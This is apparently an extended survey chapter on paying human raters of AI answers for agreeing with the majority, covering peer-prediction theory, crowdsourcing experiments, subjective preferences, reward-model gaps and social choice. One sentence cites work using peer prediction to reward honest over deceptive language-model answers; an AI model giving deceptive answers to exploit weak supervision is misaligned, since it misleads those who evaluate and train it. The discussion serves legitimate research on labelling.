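A rater who reads carefully still has to judge what the others will notice. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, analyse this problem for two players who earn more the closer their answers are. They prove that such payments can draw out common knowledge, meaning what both players know, both know that both know, and so on. Reporting the best answer based on common knowledge is a strict equilibrium, so a player who alone departs from it earns less. There is no such guarantee for answers that draw on private knowledge.

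Their proof that players may do even worse than this uses a small numerical example, which is easy to restate with preference pairs. Suppose that answer A is better in 40% of pairs. In another 35%, B is better because A contains a hidden error, and in the remaining 25%, B is better because A contains an obvious error. An expert always knows whether A contains an error but cannot tell whether a layperson would notice it. The layperson notices only obvious errors. When she sees none, she thinks A is better, because A is better in 40 of every 75 pairs without an obvious error, or 53%.

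Suppose the two raters earn 1 if they agree and nothing otherwise, and both start out sincere. When the expert finds an error, there is a 58% chance (35 out of 60) that it is hidden, in which case the layperson votes for A. The expert therefore earns more on average by voting for A too. The expert already votes for A when there is no error, and so now always votes for A. The layperson can work this out, so she votes for A even when the error is obvious. Both raters now vote for A on every pair, although B is better in 60% of all pairs and they both know it is better in 25% of all pairs.

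Raters need only two steps of reasoning to reach this result, so they don't have to be unusually calculating. But they do have to know how often each type of error occurs and think about each other's votes. People who simply vote for the answer they prefer would avoid the problem, and whether paid crowd workers do so is a question for experiments.

Waggoner and Chen find that the type of question matters too. If the players estimate an average and their pay falls with the squared distance between their answers, this kind of reasoning always leads them to the estimate based on common knowledge. It may not do so when they report the most likely option, as raters do when they choose between two answers. Asking raters for numbers instead of votes would not help with the pairs in the example, because the expert and the layperson know in common only that B is better 60% of the time. If they estimated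 the probability that B is better, they would end up reporting 60% for every pair, whatever errors they had found.

Waggoner and Chen prove that if an operator cannot check the answers and assumes nothing about what the raters know, no payment rule can guarantee a strict equilibrium that reveals more than common knowledge, because a well-informed rater may face others who know too little to expose a false report. They also show that virtually every such rule has uninformative equilibria. A rule that rewards more than matching the majority can therefore improve on a simple majority payment only by assuming something about the raters, and it may still have uninformative equilibria.

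### Making the fair answer the obvious one

In a 2022 blog post, Jinzhe Tan argued that the Schelling point is likely to be the simplest answer, not the most correct one. Abeer Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, replied that Kleros jurors read evidence and apply the court's written policies rather than choosing between interchangeable options, so jurors deliberating independently should be able to tell which outcome is fairer. Sharma also argues that some principles, such as the condemnation of bribery, may be so widely shared that jurors from any culture would agree on them, and that stakes and appeals should make lazy voting unprofitable on average.

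The claim about lazy voting is too strong, given Kleros's own account of how large the deposits must be when one outcome usually wins. The point about policies and evidence is better, because raters need some reason to expect each other to vote sincerely and carefully, and a clear instruction can give them one. If the developer tells everyone to choose the answer whose code runs, each rater can expect the others to test the code.

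Instructing raters to prefer the medically correct answer does not assure the pharmacist on the panel that the others can recognise a dangerous dose, but giving them evidence could. Suppose the developer gives everyone a table of safe doses and tells them to check it, and this raises each rater's chance of noticing the error from 30% to 60%. Then r falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the pharmacist earns 2.6 more by voting for the correct answer than by voting for the dangerous one. But the developer has to know in advance that the dose needs checking, in which case it might be cheaper to ask a pharmacist.

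Hochgürtel and Eidenmueller object that disputes reach a court because reasonable people disagree about the facts or the rules. Appealing to fairness doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the parties usually disagree about what is fair too. This objection has less force against preference labels, since a developer can send a pair to a panel without anyone having contested it. In many pairs, one answer is plainly better, and raters can safely expect each other to see it. They have less reason to expect this when the difference is slight or takes knowledge to see. If a rater thinks the others are only 55% likely to choose the better answer, Q is 1.3 in the three-rater panel, which is too low to make reading worthwhile under Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's effort function.

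Sharma also lists conditions that research has found crowds need to judge well, including independent thinking, and grants that this one may seem to rule out a system where each juror tries to match the rest. Sharma responds that Kleros jurors can publish their analyses and debate cases in chat groups. This would help the pharmacist, who could point out the dangerous dose before anyone voted. But discussion would not make the jurors' judgements independent, and raters could use the same chat group to agree to vote for whichever answer is on the left. Lesaege and colleagues recognise that they cannot stop jurors from communicating, and rely partly on appeals, because jurors cannot talk to people who have not yet been drawn. A panel of raters without appeals lacks that safeguard.

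By the time of Sharma's reply, 779 Kleros jurors had resolved 1,365 disputes, so Sharma argued that critics should be able to look for flaws in practice. But we cannot tell from the rulings alone how often jurors voted against their own judgement, or how often the majority was wrong. Tan had proposed an experiment comparing juries paid for agreement with ordinary juries, and Sharma agreed it was worth doing.

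## Experiments that paid crowd workers for agreement

Nobody appears to have run Tan's experiment on jurors, but researchers have run similar ones on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short tasks for small sums. Workers paid for agreement might take more care, report what they expect others to say instead of what they think, or gradually settle on an answer that has nothing to do with the item, such as always picking the first option. All three can raise agreement, so a developer cannot tell which has happened from a study that measures only agreement.

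### Tasks where paying for matches helped

*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) describes an early experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) that compared many payment schemes on one task, classifying the type of content on a website. The schemes that rewarded agreement worked best. Accuracy varied considerably with the difficulty of the task, and it improved when workers had both a financial incentive and a reason to think about how their peers would respond. Shaw and colleagues concluded that thinking about other people's answers made workers more objective. It may have led workers to check the website more carefully, but it may also have led them to just give the answer they expected from their peers, and either could have raised their scores.

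Faltings and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment in which Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. Workers earned a bonus if their count matched that of one randomly chosen peer. The bonus made the counts more accurate, and it helped more than checking workers against the known correct answer. Telling workers that their answers would become the standard for judging later workers also improved their performance. Workers couldn't earn more under that arrangement by guessing a peer's answer, so the improvement probably came from extra care. But counting nouns is a nearly ideal task for matching payments, because there is one correct count, most people who know English can find it, and no wrong count stands out as the one that others will give.

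Rao, Huang and Fu, in *What Will Others Choose?* (2013), used a task with less obvious answers. They showed workers five photographs taken inside a building and asked them to place a pin on a floor plan where the camera had stood. They told 50 workers that their pay depended on being close to the true location, and 53 that it depended on being close to where most other workers put the pin. Both groups were offered 15 cents. After removing workers who had placed pins outside the building or in nearly the same spot every time, they compared the remaining 41 workers in the first group with the remaining 43 in the second.

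The workers told to match the majority found the true location more often than the workers told to find it, and the difference was significant in a test across the five photographs (p < 0.001). Their pins also clustered more tightly, with distances about 16% shorter on average. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the same workers judged all five photographs, so a group that happened to include more people who were good with maps would have done better on every one.

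Surprisingly, workers did worse when paid for identifying the true location, which was what the researchers wanted, than when paid for matching the majority. Rao and colleagues suggest that the majority scheme may have deterred careless workers or made the others think harder about what people would choose, but they acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The exclusions don't support the first, since they removed 18% of the workers paid for the true location and 19% of those paid for matching.

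The hardest photograph showed none of the features marked on the floor plan, but it included an exit sign. Many workers assumed that the sign marked the exit, when it only pointed towards it. The largest cluster of pins under both schemes was at the wrong location suggested by the sign, and this cluster was larger under the majority scheme. Using the most popular location as the label would have produced an error under either scheme, and paying for matches would have made the wrong label look better supported.

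### Common mistakes and hard items

Faltings and colleagues point out that the earlier agreement experiments used tasks whose possible answers were about equally likely. If one answer is much more common than the rest, paying workers for matching each other rewards them for giving that answer regardless of what they see. To study such a bias, Faltings and colleagues asked workers to count the phones, cameras and binoculars visible in a photograph of a crowd, and biased some of them by saying that earlier images had contained 60 on average. The correct count was 34.

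With no bonus, workers' mean error was 1.1 without the hint and 5.6 with it. Even a hint that gave the correct number raised the error to 2.9. Hiring more workers would not remove an error that they share. Paying them to match each other would give them another reason to follow the hint if they thought others had seen it too. Raters who know that the longer of two AI answers usually wins have a similar hint. Faltings and colleagues tried a bonus that pays more for matching on an uncommon answer, and report that it corrected the bias and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

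Many preference pairs are also hard to judge. In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016) compared easy and difficult items in a trial in May and June 2015. Each of 1,135 workers read ten tweets and chose each author's main emotion from 20 categories plus "no emotion" and "other". Some workers received tweets whose emotion was clear, while others received tweets that were sarcastic or confusing or that contained negated emotional words.

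Every worker earned 50 cents and could earn a 10-cent bonus. The researchers varied only the sentence that explained how to qualify for the bonus. Depending on the version, workers had to show extra effort, be accurate according to experts, win the approval of professors, agree with other workers, give answers that were "more surprisingly common" than predicted, or give novel answers that agreed with others'. About 95 workers saw each version at each level of difficulty.

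The wording had no detectable effect on the easy tweets. On the difficult ones, workers asked for answers that were both agreed and novel matched their peers more often than workers who saw any other version. They also scored highest for correctness, although the paper reports a significant advantage only over workers asked to make an effort. Simply asking workers to agree with others is the version closest to a majority-agreement payment, but it did not produce significantly more agreement than asking them to make an effort. The trial therefore gives such payments little support, even on its measure of agreement.

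Madjiheurem and colleagues had no outside answer key, so they pooled the labels from all six versions. They counted a label as correct if it was the most common one for that tweet, or had at least half as many votes as the most common one. Each version supplied about a sixth of the labels, so no single group could decide the correct labels on its own. But if most workers missed the sarcasm in a tweet, their wrong label was counted as correct. Every worker also had the chance of a bonus, so the trial had no flat-pay group to compare with workers paid for agreement.

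### A game in which the researchers knew the truth

In all these tasks, researchers could only infer what each worker privately believed. Gao, Mao and colleagues avoided this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) by giving each player private information. Players imagined trick-or-treating at a house that was equally likely to be either of two types. Both types gave out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one and 70% at the other. Each player secretly received one sweet and then reported its kind to a clown. Players knew from the instructions that they could claim either kind and that the clown could not check.

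Gao and colleagues used the game to test peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score each report against other people's reports and are meant to reward honesty. They ran 861 games with 1,988 players, most of them in groups of three or four who stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of what their partners had claimed in earlier rounds. Each player earned a dollar plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

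Under one of the rules, players in groups of three earned 1.50 for a round if their claim matched that of a randomly chosen partner and 0.10 if it did not. Two honest players match 63% of the time, so players in an honest group each earn an average of 0.98 per round, compared with 1.50 if all three always claim gummy bears.

Honesty is still each player's best choice if she expects the others to be honest. When a player has an M&M, her partner has one too 59% of the time. But if more than about 15% of the other players always claim gummy bears, the chance that her partner will say "M&M's" falls below half (0.59 × 0.85 ≈ 0.5), and she earns more by claiming gummy bears herself. The threshold would be the same in the staked panel of three, because a rater there also earns more by casting the vote that each of the others is more likely to cast.

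At the start, 32% of players were honest. By the end, 36% of the games had settled on everyone claiming gummy bears, and fewer than 4% on everyone telling the truth. Gummy bears were slightly more common overall, at 55%, and players said in exit surveys that they had deliberately coordinated on them for that reason. Under another rule, which paid more for matching on M&M's than on gummy bears, about 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's and 5% with everyone being honest.

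When all the players in a group agree to claim gummy bears, any two players' claims match 100% of the time, compared with 63% when players report honestly. But the coordinated claims identify the type of house no better than a coin toss, whereas a majority of three honest players would identify it 84% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tried to make coordination unattractive with two more complicated rules for groups of four. Under the first, if everybody made the same claim, any player could earn more by switching. Under the second, a unanimous group earned only 0.15 a round, compared with an average of 0.50 for an honest group. Almost no games settled on unanimous claims, but none settled on honesty either. Under the first rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to random, possibly because they could not work out what the payment table rewarded.

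Honesty was much more common under flat pay. The player was honest throughout in about two-thirds of the 411 games that paid a single player 0.90 a round whatever she claimed. These players saw no one else's claims, so the payment may not account for the whole difference. Gao and colleagues suspect that telling the truth was the easiest option under flat pay.

Telling the truth about a preference pair is harder, because a rater has to read two answers before she has an opinion to report. Under flat pay, the easiest thing is to click without reading. Faltings and colleagues raise the related objection that the candy experiment was a repeated game, not a task that required significant effort. Its result is therefore good evidence that people can learn to coordinate without talking, but weak evidence that flat pay would produce better preference labels.

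Raters in a staked panel would also have a different reason to coordinate. The candy players raised their average pay by more than half when they all made the same claim, because the operator paid for every match. In the earlier example of a staked panel, the total payment is fixed, so coordinating would save the raters the effort of reading but would not raise their average pay.

Raters would find it harder to learn to coordinate if each pair went to a new panel, or if they were paid in batches so that they could not see which votes had won. Liu and Chen assume in their model that workers do not collude, but they conjecture that collusion is much harder to rule out when the same workers keep returning. Raters who judge thousands of pairs are returning workers even if they never have the same panel twice, and they could discover that longer answers usually win without knowing who their partners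 are.

### Bonuses, penalties and stakes

None of these experiments took a deposit that workers could lose. The nearest evidence is a 2011 study by Harris, which Faltings and colleagues also describe. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well job applications fitted a job description. Harris compared their ratings with an experienced recruiter's, and either rewarded workers for agreeing or punished them for disagreeing. Incentives made the ratings more accurate, and bonuses worked best.

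Harris's comparison is mild evidence against relying on penalties. But the workers had to match an expert, so those who knew the right answer had no reason to hide it. In a staked panel, a larger penalty might make raters read more carefully but would also discourage honest dissent, and the comparison cannot show which effect would be larger.

The amounts at stake were also much smaller relative to pay. In the emotion trial, a worker who missed the bonus still received five-sixths of the maximum. In the staked panel, a rater who votes with the minority loses 10, more than three times the average earnings of 3 per pair. Employers on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work, but Faltings and colleagues recommend this only in extreme cases. They consider it very harsh because workers whose results are rejected too often can lose access to the site.

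A stake and a larger bonus can create the same financial incentives, but some people may work harder to avoid losing their own money than to earn the same amount. No published experiment appears to have compared a stake with an equivalent bonus in a task that pays workers for matching the majority.

### What a trial on AI answers would need

No published trial appears to have paid people for agreeing about pairs of AI answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply the idea to AI systems, using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when strong supervision is unavailable. Their rules are designed to reward honest and informative answers over deceptive ones. Because the participants are models, the results provide little evidence about how people would behave with their own money at risk.

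The existing experiments suggest how to design one that separates three possible effects of payment: workers may try harder, misreport their private information, or stop using it. An answer key alone is not enough, because a worker can give the correct answer either by working it out or by guessing that others will give it. The key can distinguish the two only where the popular answer is wrong, as it was with the exit sign. Researchers who know each participant's private information, as Gao and colleagues did, can also tell who is misreporting it and who has stopped using it. But their players did not have to work for the information, so the game could not measure whether payment makes people work harder. The emotion trial had neither an independent answer key nor a record of private opinions, so it cannot separate any of the three effects.

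A developer could combine these features by planting an error in one answer of each pair and making the faulty answer longer or more fluent in half the pairs. One group of raters would receive a flat fee. A second group would learn before reading that their pay depended on matching the majority. A third group would read the pair and record an opinion for the flat fee, then learn that they could earn more by matching the others' final votes.

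Payment could not affect how carefully the third group read the first pair, so any difference between their opinions and their votes on that pair would come mainly from guesses about other raters. Each person could contribute only one pair to this comparison, because they would already know about the payment when they read later pairs. If the second group voted more accurately on their first pair than the third group did, the most likely reason would be more careful reading. Some people may stick to an opinion once they have recorded it. If so, the third group's results would understate how often raters vote against their own judgement.

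Coordination takes longer to appear, so the second group would need to keep judging pairs and learning the results. The 20 rounds that Gao and colleagues used would be a reasonable minimum. If agreement rose over time while accuracy fell on pairs where the longer answer was wrong, raters would probably be learning to choose the longer answer. Varying the order of the two answers between raters would prevent them from agreeing by always choosing the one on the left.

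A fourth group could face the same gap between winning and losing as the second, but with part of it coming from a deposit. Each group would need about 1,100 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%. At 50 cents per comparison, the basic fees would be about $550 per group. The first-pair comparison would need about 1,100 different people in each group, and recruiting that many willing to put down a deposit might be harder than paying them.

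## Subjective questions: what the majority payment measures when no answer is correct

Researchers can check votes against a planted error, but in many preference pairs neither answer is wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a poem about a lost dog, and one answer rhymes while the other doesn't. Readers can reasonably prefer either one, depending on whether they like rhyme. A panel paid for agreement will still choose one, and the developer needs to know what that choice measures.

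### From a rater's own taste to a forecast

A rater on flat pay who is asked "Which do you prefer?" can answer by reading both poems. If she is paid for agreeing with the majority, she has to predict which poem most of the other raters will pick, even if the wording of the question stays the same.

She can still do best by voting for the poem she prefers. Suppose she has no idea how popular rhyme is and considers every split of opinion equally likely. If she prefers the unrhymed poem, her best estimate is that two-thirds of other people do too, so a sincere vote pays best. She has a reason to vote against her taste only when she knows something about other people's, such as that rhyming poems usually win. Majority payment therefore distorts votes most when raters know what most people like.

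Voting for the answer most other raters like may not be a rater's best choice, because the others are also trying to predict the majority. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) asked some people to pick an item, others to guess what a picker had chosen, and others to match a partner who was also trying to match them. When the items were Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, the most common choice was Jaguar among the pickers, Ferrari among the guessers and Ford among the people trying to match. Ford may have stood out as the only one of the four not known for fast or luxurious cars.

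Raters on a staked panel are in the same position as the people who chose Ford. Their verdict could be an answer that few of them like and few expect the others to like. This is less likely with two poems than with four cars, but a poem could still stand out for its length or its place on the screen. It is hard to predict when raters will reason this way. Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments. One suggested that people look for the choice that would work best for the group, and the other suggested that they anticipate each other's first inclinations.

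### What happens to a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of the pool prefers the rhyming poem, A, and 40% prefers the unrhymed poem, B. If everyone votes sincerely, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41. Now suppose the operator pays for agreement and the raters know which poem is more popular. In the panel of three with stakes of 10, voting for B at first costs an average of 2.6 more per pair than voting for A. If 35 of every 40 raters who prefer B switch, the split becomes 95/5 and the gap becomes ln(95/5), or 2.94. Each switch also raises the average cost of voting for B, which reaches 11.7 per pair at the 95/5 split.

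Poem A wins either way, but the reward model now places it seven times as far above B. The developer also can't recover the original split from the votes, because pools split 60/40 and 90/10 could both produce a 95/5 vote.

The size of the gap matters because a reward model has to weigh one quality against another. Suppose 80% of people prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, a gap of 1.39, while 60% prefer a formal tone to a casual one, a gap of 0.41. If the scores add up, a correct but casual answer scores 0.98 more than an incorrect but formal one, and the model predicts that 73% of people would choose it. If payment pushes both splits to 95/5, correctness and formality each add 2.94 to the score, and the two answers tie.

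Training only on each panel's verdict can exaggerate a gap even when raters aren't paid for agreeing. If a pool favors A 60/40, a majority of three sincere raters chooses A 65% of the time and a majority of 25 does so 85% of the time, which would give gaps of 0.61 and 1.70. Training on every individual vote avoids this distortion, but it cannot recover opinions that raters concealed.

### How often raters disagree, and about what

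*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Raters favoured opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

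Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause. The most common causes are below, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
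| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

One of the disputed prompts asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed considerations for 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters as a group tend to favour longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about length. If raters know the general tendency and earn money for matching the majority, those who prefer the shorter answer have a reason to vote for the longer one.

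Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in taste rather than mistakes by raters, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence over 75% of them. They inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the raters. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs, they agreed moderately on the full list of causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but mistakes, where "correct" has the clearest meaning, account for a minority of the disagreements in both datasets.

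They also tested whether reward models can detect disputed pairs, which should have a smaller gap between the two answers' scores than pairs on which raters agree. The models mostly failed. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap was 1.57 for pairs with high agreement and 1.34 for pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite answers. For Bradley–Terry models trained on combined labels, a strongly disputed pair had a smaller gap than a pair with high agreement only 46% of the time in MultiPref and 48% in HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance. A language model used as a judge did no better on MultiPref, where it picked a winner in 74% of disputed pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

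Training the Bradley–Terry models on every rater's label made almost no difference, so sincere individual votes alone would not solve the problem. Results improved with a model that predicts both an answer's average score and how much opinions of it vary. This model recognised disputed pairs 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred answer about as well as the ordinary models. But it learns how opinions vary from the differences between raters' labels, and most of those differences disappear before training if majority payment turns a 60/40 split into 95/5.

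### Votes with no preference behind them

Two raters who disagree may have different tastes, or one of them may have no preference and be choosing arbitrarily. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether raters have preferences before deciding how to combine them. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

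They draw on two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, were often only weakly related. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so changing the wording can change the choice. Choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend an option they did not pick, raise a similar doubt.

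In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, one person gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as problems with the task, such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. They classified only inconsistent scores, so these numbers do not mean that most labels reflect no preference.

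PluriHarms is a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. But three pairs are very few, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

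Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the labels. The less consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's classification of 18.6% of the prompts. This evidence is weaker, because they measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, compared with random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully separated mild requests from dangerous ones could count as inconsistent. They report in an appendix that verdicts changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did, but do not show how these counts produce the 18.6%.

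Both datasets contain scores for single items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that inconsistent choices can be informative. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A.

Raters with no preference distort the labels more when their pay depends on agreement, because they can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose half the pool has no view about the two poems, and the other half prefers the rhyming one by 60 to 40. On flat pay, the indifferent raters choose at random, so the rhyming poem gets 55% of the votes and the gap is 0.20. On majority payment, they can vote for the likely winner without misreporting an opinion, since they have none. If they all do so, the rhyming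 poem gets 80% and the gap is 1.39, even if everyone with a preference votes sincerely.

A stake may make raters read more carefully, but it can't give them a preference when they have none, as may happen with a routine greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend having raters judge some items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this basic check adds 5–10% to the cost. But a rater who has learned that rhyming poems win the majority vote will choose the same poem both times, whether or not she likes it. The developer would learn more about preferences by running the check with raters on flat pay.

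### What the developer wants raters for

Whether this matters to a developer depends on why it asked people for their preferences. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence and exercising authority.

A rater who extends the designers' judgement tries to answer as the designers would in cases the designers have no time to examine. Coyne gives the example of whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, which a company is largely entitled to decide. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Majority payment can work here if every rater knows the company's policy,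 because the policy is then the obvious thing to match. Designers would usually do better to label some pairs themselves and pay raters for matching those labels, since a rater who understood the policy would then earn the bonus even if the others did not.

Raters who supply evidence may be reporting on a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or on a community's views, such as whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular songs. Paying for agreement can work for factual questions if most raters can recognise the fact, although Coyne would select people with relevant expertise. For questions about a community's views, Coyne thinks developers should use the percentage of people who hold each view, because they want to learn how opinion is divided. If paying for agreement moves a vote from 60/40 to 95/5, developers get the wrong percentages.

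Raters have authority when they have some right to decide the question. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The panel acts as a "mini-legislature", and its votes have authority because its members represent the public, provided that the developer has agreed to be bound by them. Choosing members at random supports their claim to represent the public, but paying them to vote with the majority undermines it, much as it would in a real legislature.

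The staked arrangement therefore combines parts that suit different roles. The random draw suits labels meant to carry authority or measure public opinion, while payment for agreement suits labels about company policy or matters of fact. Coyne calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat" and recommends collecting labels separately for each quality a developer cares about. A developer could pay for agreement when asking whether an answer follows a written policy, and pay a flat fee when asking which poem people prefer.

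### When a forecast of the majority is useful

A developer that wants to know whether a reply is rude may care more about the common standard than about any one rater's sensitivities. Paying people to match each other helps filter out personal quirks, which is why Krupka and Weber used it to measure social norms. But a common standard can miss something that only a few people can notice. Coyne cites the philosophical view that often only people in a particular social position can anticipate how something will harm them. If only one rater in ten recognises a phrase as a slur, that rater earns more by voting as if it weren't one.

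Clear guidelines strengthen the case for majority payment because they give everyone the same target. But disagreement between raters is one way a developer learns that its guidelines are unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each may apply her reading consistently, so showing her the same pair twice would not reveal the problem. If the developer paid them for agreement, they might all settle on one reading, and the developer would not know which one and would have less reason to rewrite the guidelines.

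A company may also want to predict how the public will react to an answer. Coyne allows that some people are good at detecting a community's views, whether or not they share them. But majority payment rewards raters for predicting the panel's votes, and the panel may differ from the public. If people willing to put down a stake mostly like blunt answers while the public doesn't, a rater who knows both facts should vote for the blunt answer to get paid.

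The developer could instead ask raters to predict what share of the public would prefer each answer, and pay them according to how close they come to the results of a separate survey, whose respondents state their own preferences for a flat fee. Forecasts are unnecessary for pairs the survey covers, so they save money only if the developer surveys just a sample of the pairs and does not tell the raters which ones.

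### Minorities and majority cycles

If payment makes nearly everyone vote for rhyming poems, a model trained on the labels may stop writing any other kind. If raters voted sincerely, the developer would see that 40% of people want something else, and could vary the answers or let users choose. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, discuss other ways to keep minority views. A model could give different answers to a controversial question with different probabilities, or give one reply that combines a few answers that together represent what people want.

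A chatbot has to answer somehow, and majority rule is the usual way to settle a disagreement. That supports counting raters' sincere votes and following the majority, but it does not require paying anyone to agree with the majority. Coyne notes that the argument for majority rule is strongest when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. People who dislike rhyme would lose every time the choice was between a rhyming poem and an unrhymed one. Some payment rules try to protect minority views by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted.

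Conitzer and colleagues also draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In their example, 23 people rank three options. If the options are chatbot answers and people compare them two at a time, A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8. No ranking fits all three results, and three well-known voting methods choose three different winners.

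A Bradley–Terry model trained only on the three majority verdicts would give A, B and C equal scores. Trained on all 69 individual votes, it would rank C first. When every pair has the same number of votes, the model ranks answers by total votes won, and C won 25, B 24 and A 20. If majority payment then pushed each comparison to 95/5, every answer would win half of its votes, and the scores would be equal again. In this case, the developer would lose the ranking as well as the strength of the preferences.

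This problem cannot arise with only two answers. For three or more, Arrow proved in 1951 that a method of combining people's rankings cannot meet all of these conditions unless one person's preferences always prevail:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- It puts A above B if everyone does.
- Its ordering of A and B depends only on how people order those two.

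Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the last condition must be relaxed. Taking a separate majority verdict on each pair enforces it, while fitting one set of scores to all the sincere votes relaxes it, because the gap between A's and C's scores then depends partly on how each did against B.

The example shows that majority cycles can occur, but it doesn't show how common they are in preference data. If people broadly agree about which answers are good, cycles should be rare. A developer could measure how often they occur by paying raters a flat rate to compare three answers to the same prompt, two at a time.

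## Payment rules that reward more than matching the majority

Paying raters for matching the majority could turn a 60/40 split into 95/5, but the obvious alternative, flat pay, gives them no financial reason to read the answers. Researchers have designed payment rules to reward careful reading without rewarding conformity. Some compare a rater's votes with other people's but adjust for how popular each answer is. Others check her votes against her own earlier ones or against pairs with known answers.

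### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each rater which answer she prefers and what share of raters will choose each one. She earns one score for her vote and another for her prediction. The score for her vote is:

vote score = log(actual share choosing that answer / average predicted share)

The logarithm is natural and the average is geometric. If raters predicted that 25% would choose B and 40% did, a vote for B earns log 1.6, or 0.47. They predicted 75% for A and 60% chose it, so a vote for A earns log 0.8, or −0.22. A vote for B earns more, even though B lost, because B was more popular than raters predicted.

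The prediction score adds up the following over all the answers:

actual share × log(her predicted share / actual share)

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so a rater does best to predict what she expects. If the two scores have equal weight, all the raters' total scores add up to zero, so the developer can add a flat fee and know the whole cost in advance. But raters who all agree to vote the same way also lose nothing on average, and they save the effort of reading.

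Honest voting pays because people's own tastes affect their guesses about other people's. Suppose everyone thinks either 10% or 40% of people prefer B, with equal probability. A rater who prefers B treats her own taste as evidence for the higher figure and expects 34% to choose B. A rater who prefers A expects only 22% to choose it. The average prediction falls between the two, so the rater who prefers B expects it to get more votes than predicted. If the others are honest, voting for B earns her 0.17 on average, while voting for A loses her 0.12. If she were paid for matching the majority, she would vote for A, because she expects B to get only about a third of the votes.

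Prelec's proof assumes that there are many raters and that they start with the same beliefs about how popular each answer might be. A panel of three is much too small. If raters predict on average that B will get 25% of the votes, even a lone vote for B gives it a 33% share and earns 0.29. A vote for A earns at most 0.29, and only when all three raters choose A. Every rater would therefore do at least as well by voting for B, even if she thought A was better.

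### Paying more for rare matches

Under the peer truth serum, raters submit only a vote. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the operator compares each vote with one other rater's. If the votes differ, the operator pays nothing. If they match, the operator pays 1 divided by the answer's base rate, which is how often raters choose that answer across all the questions.

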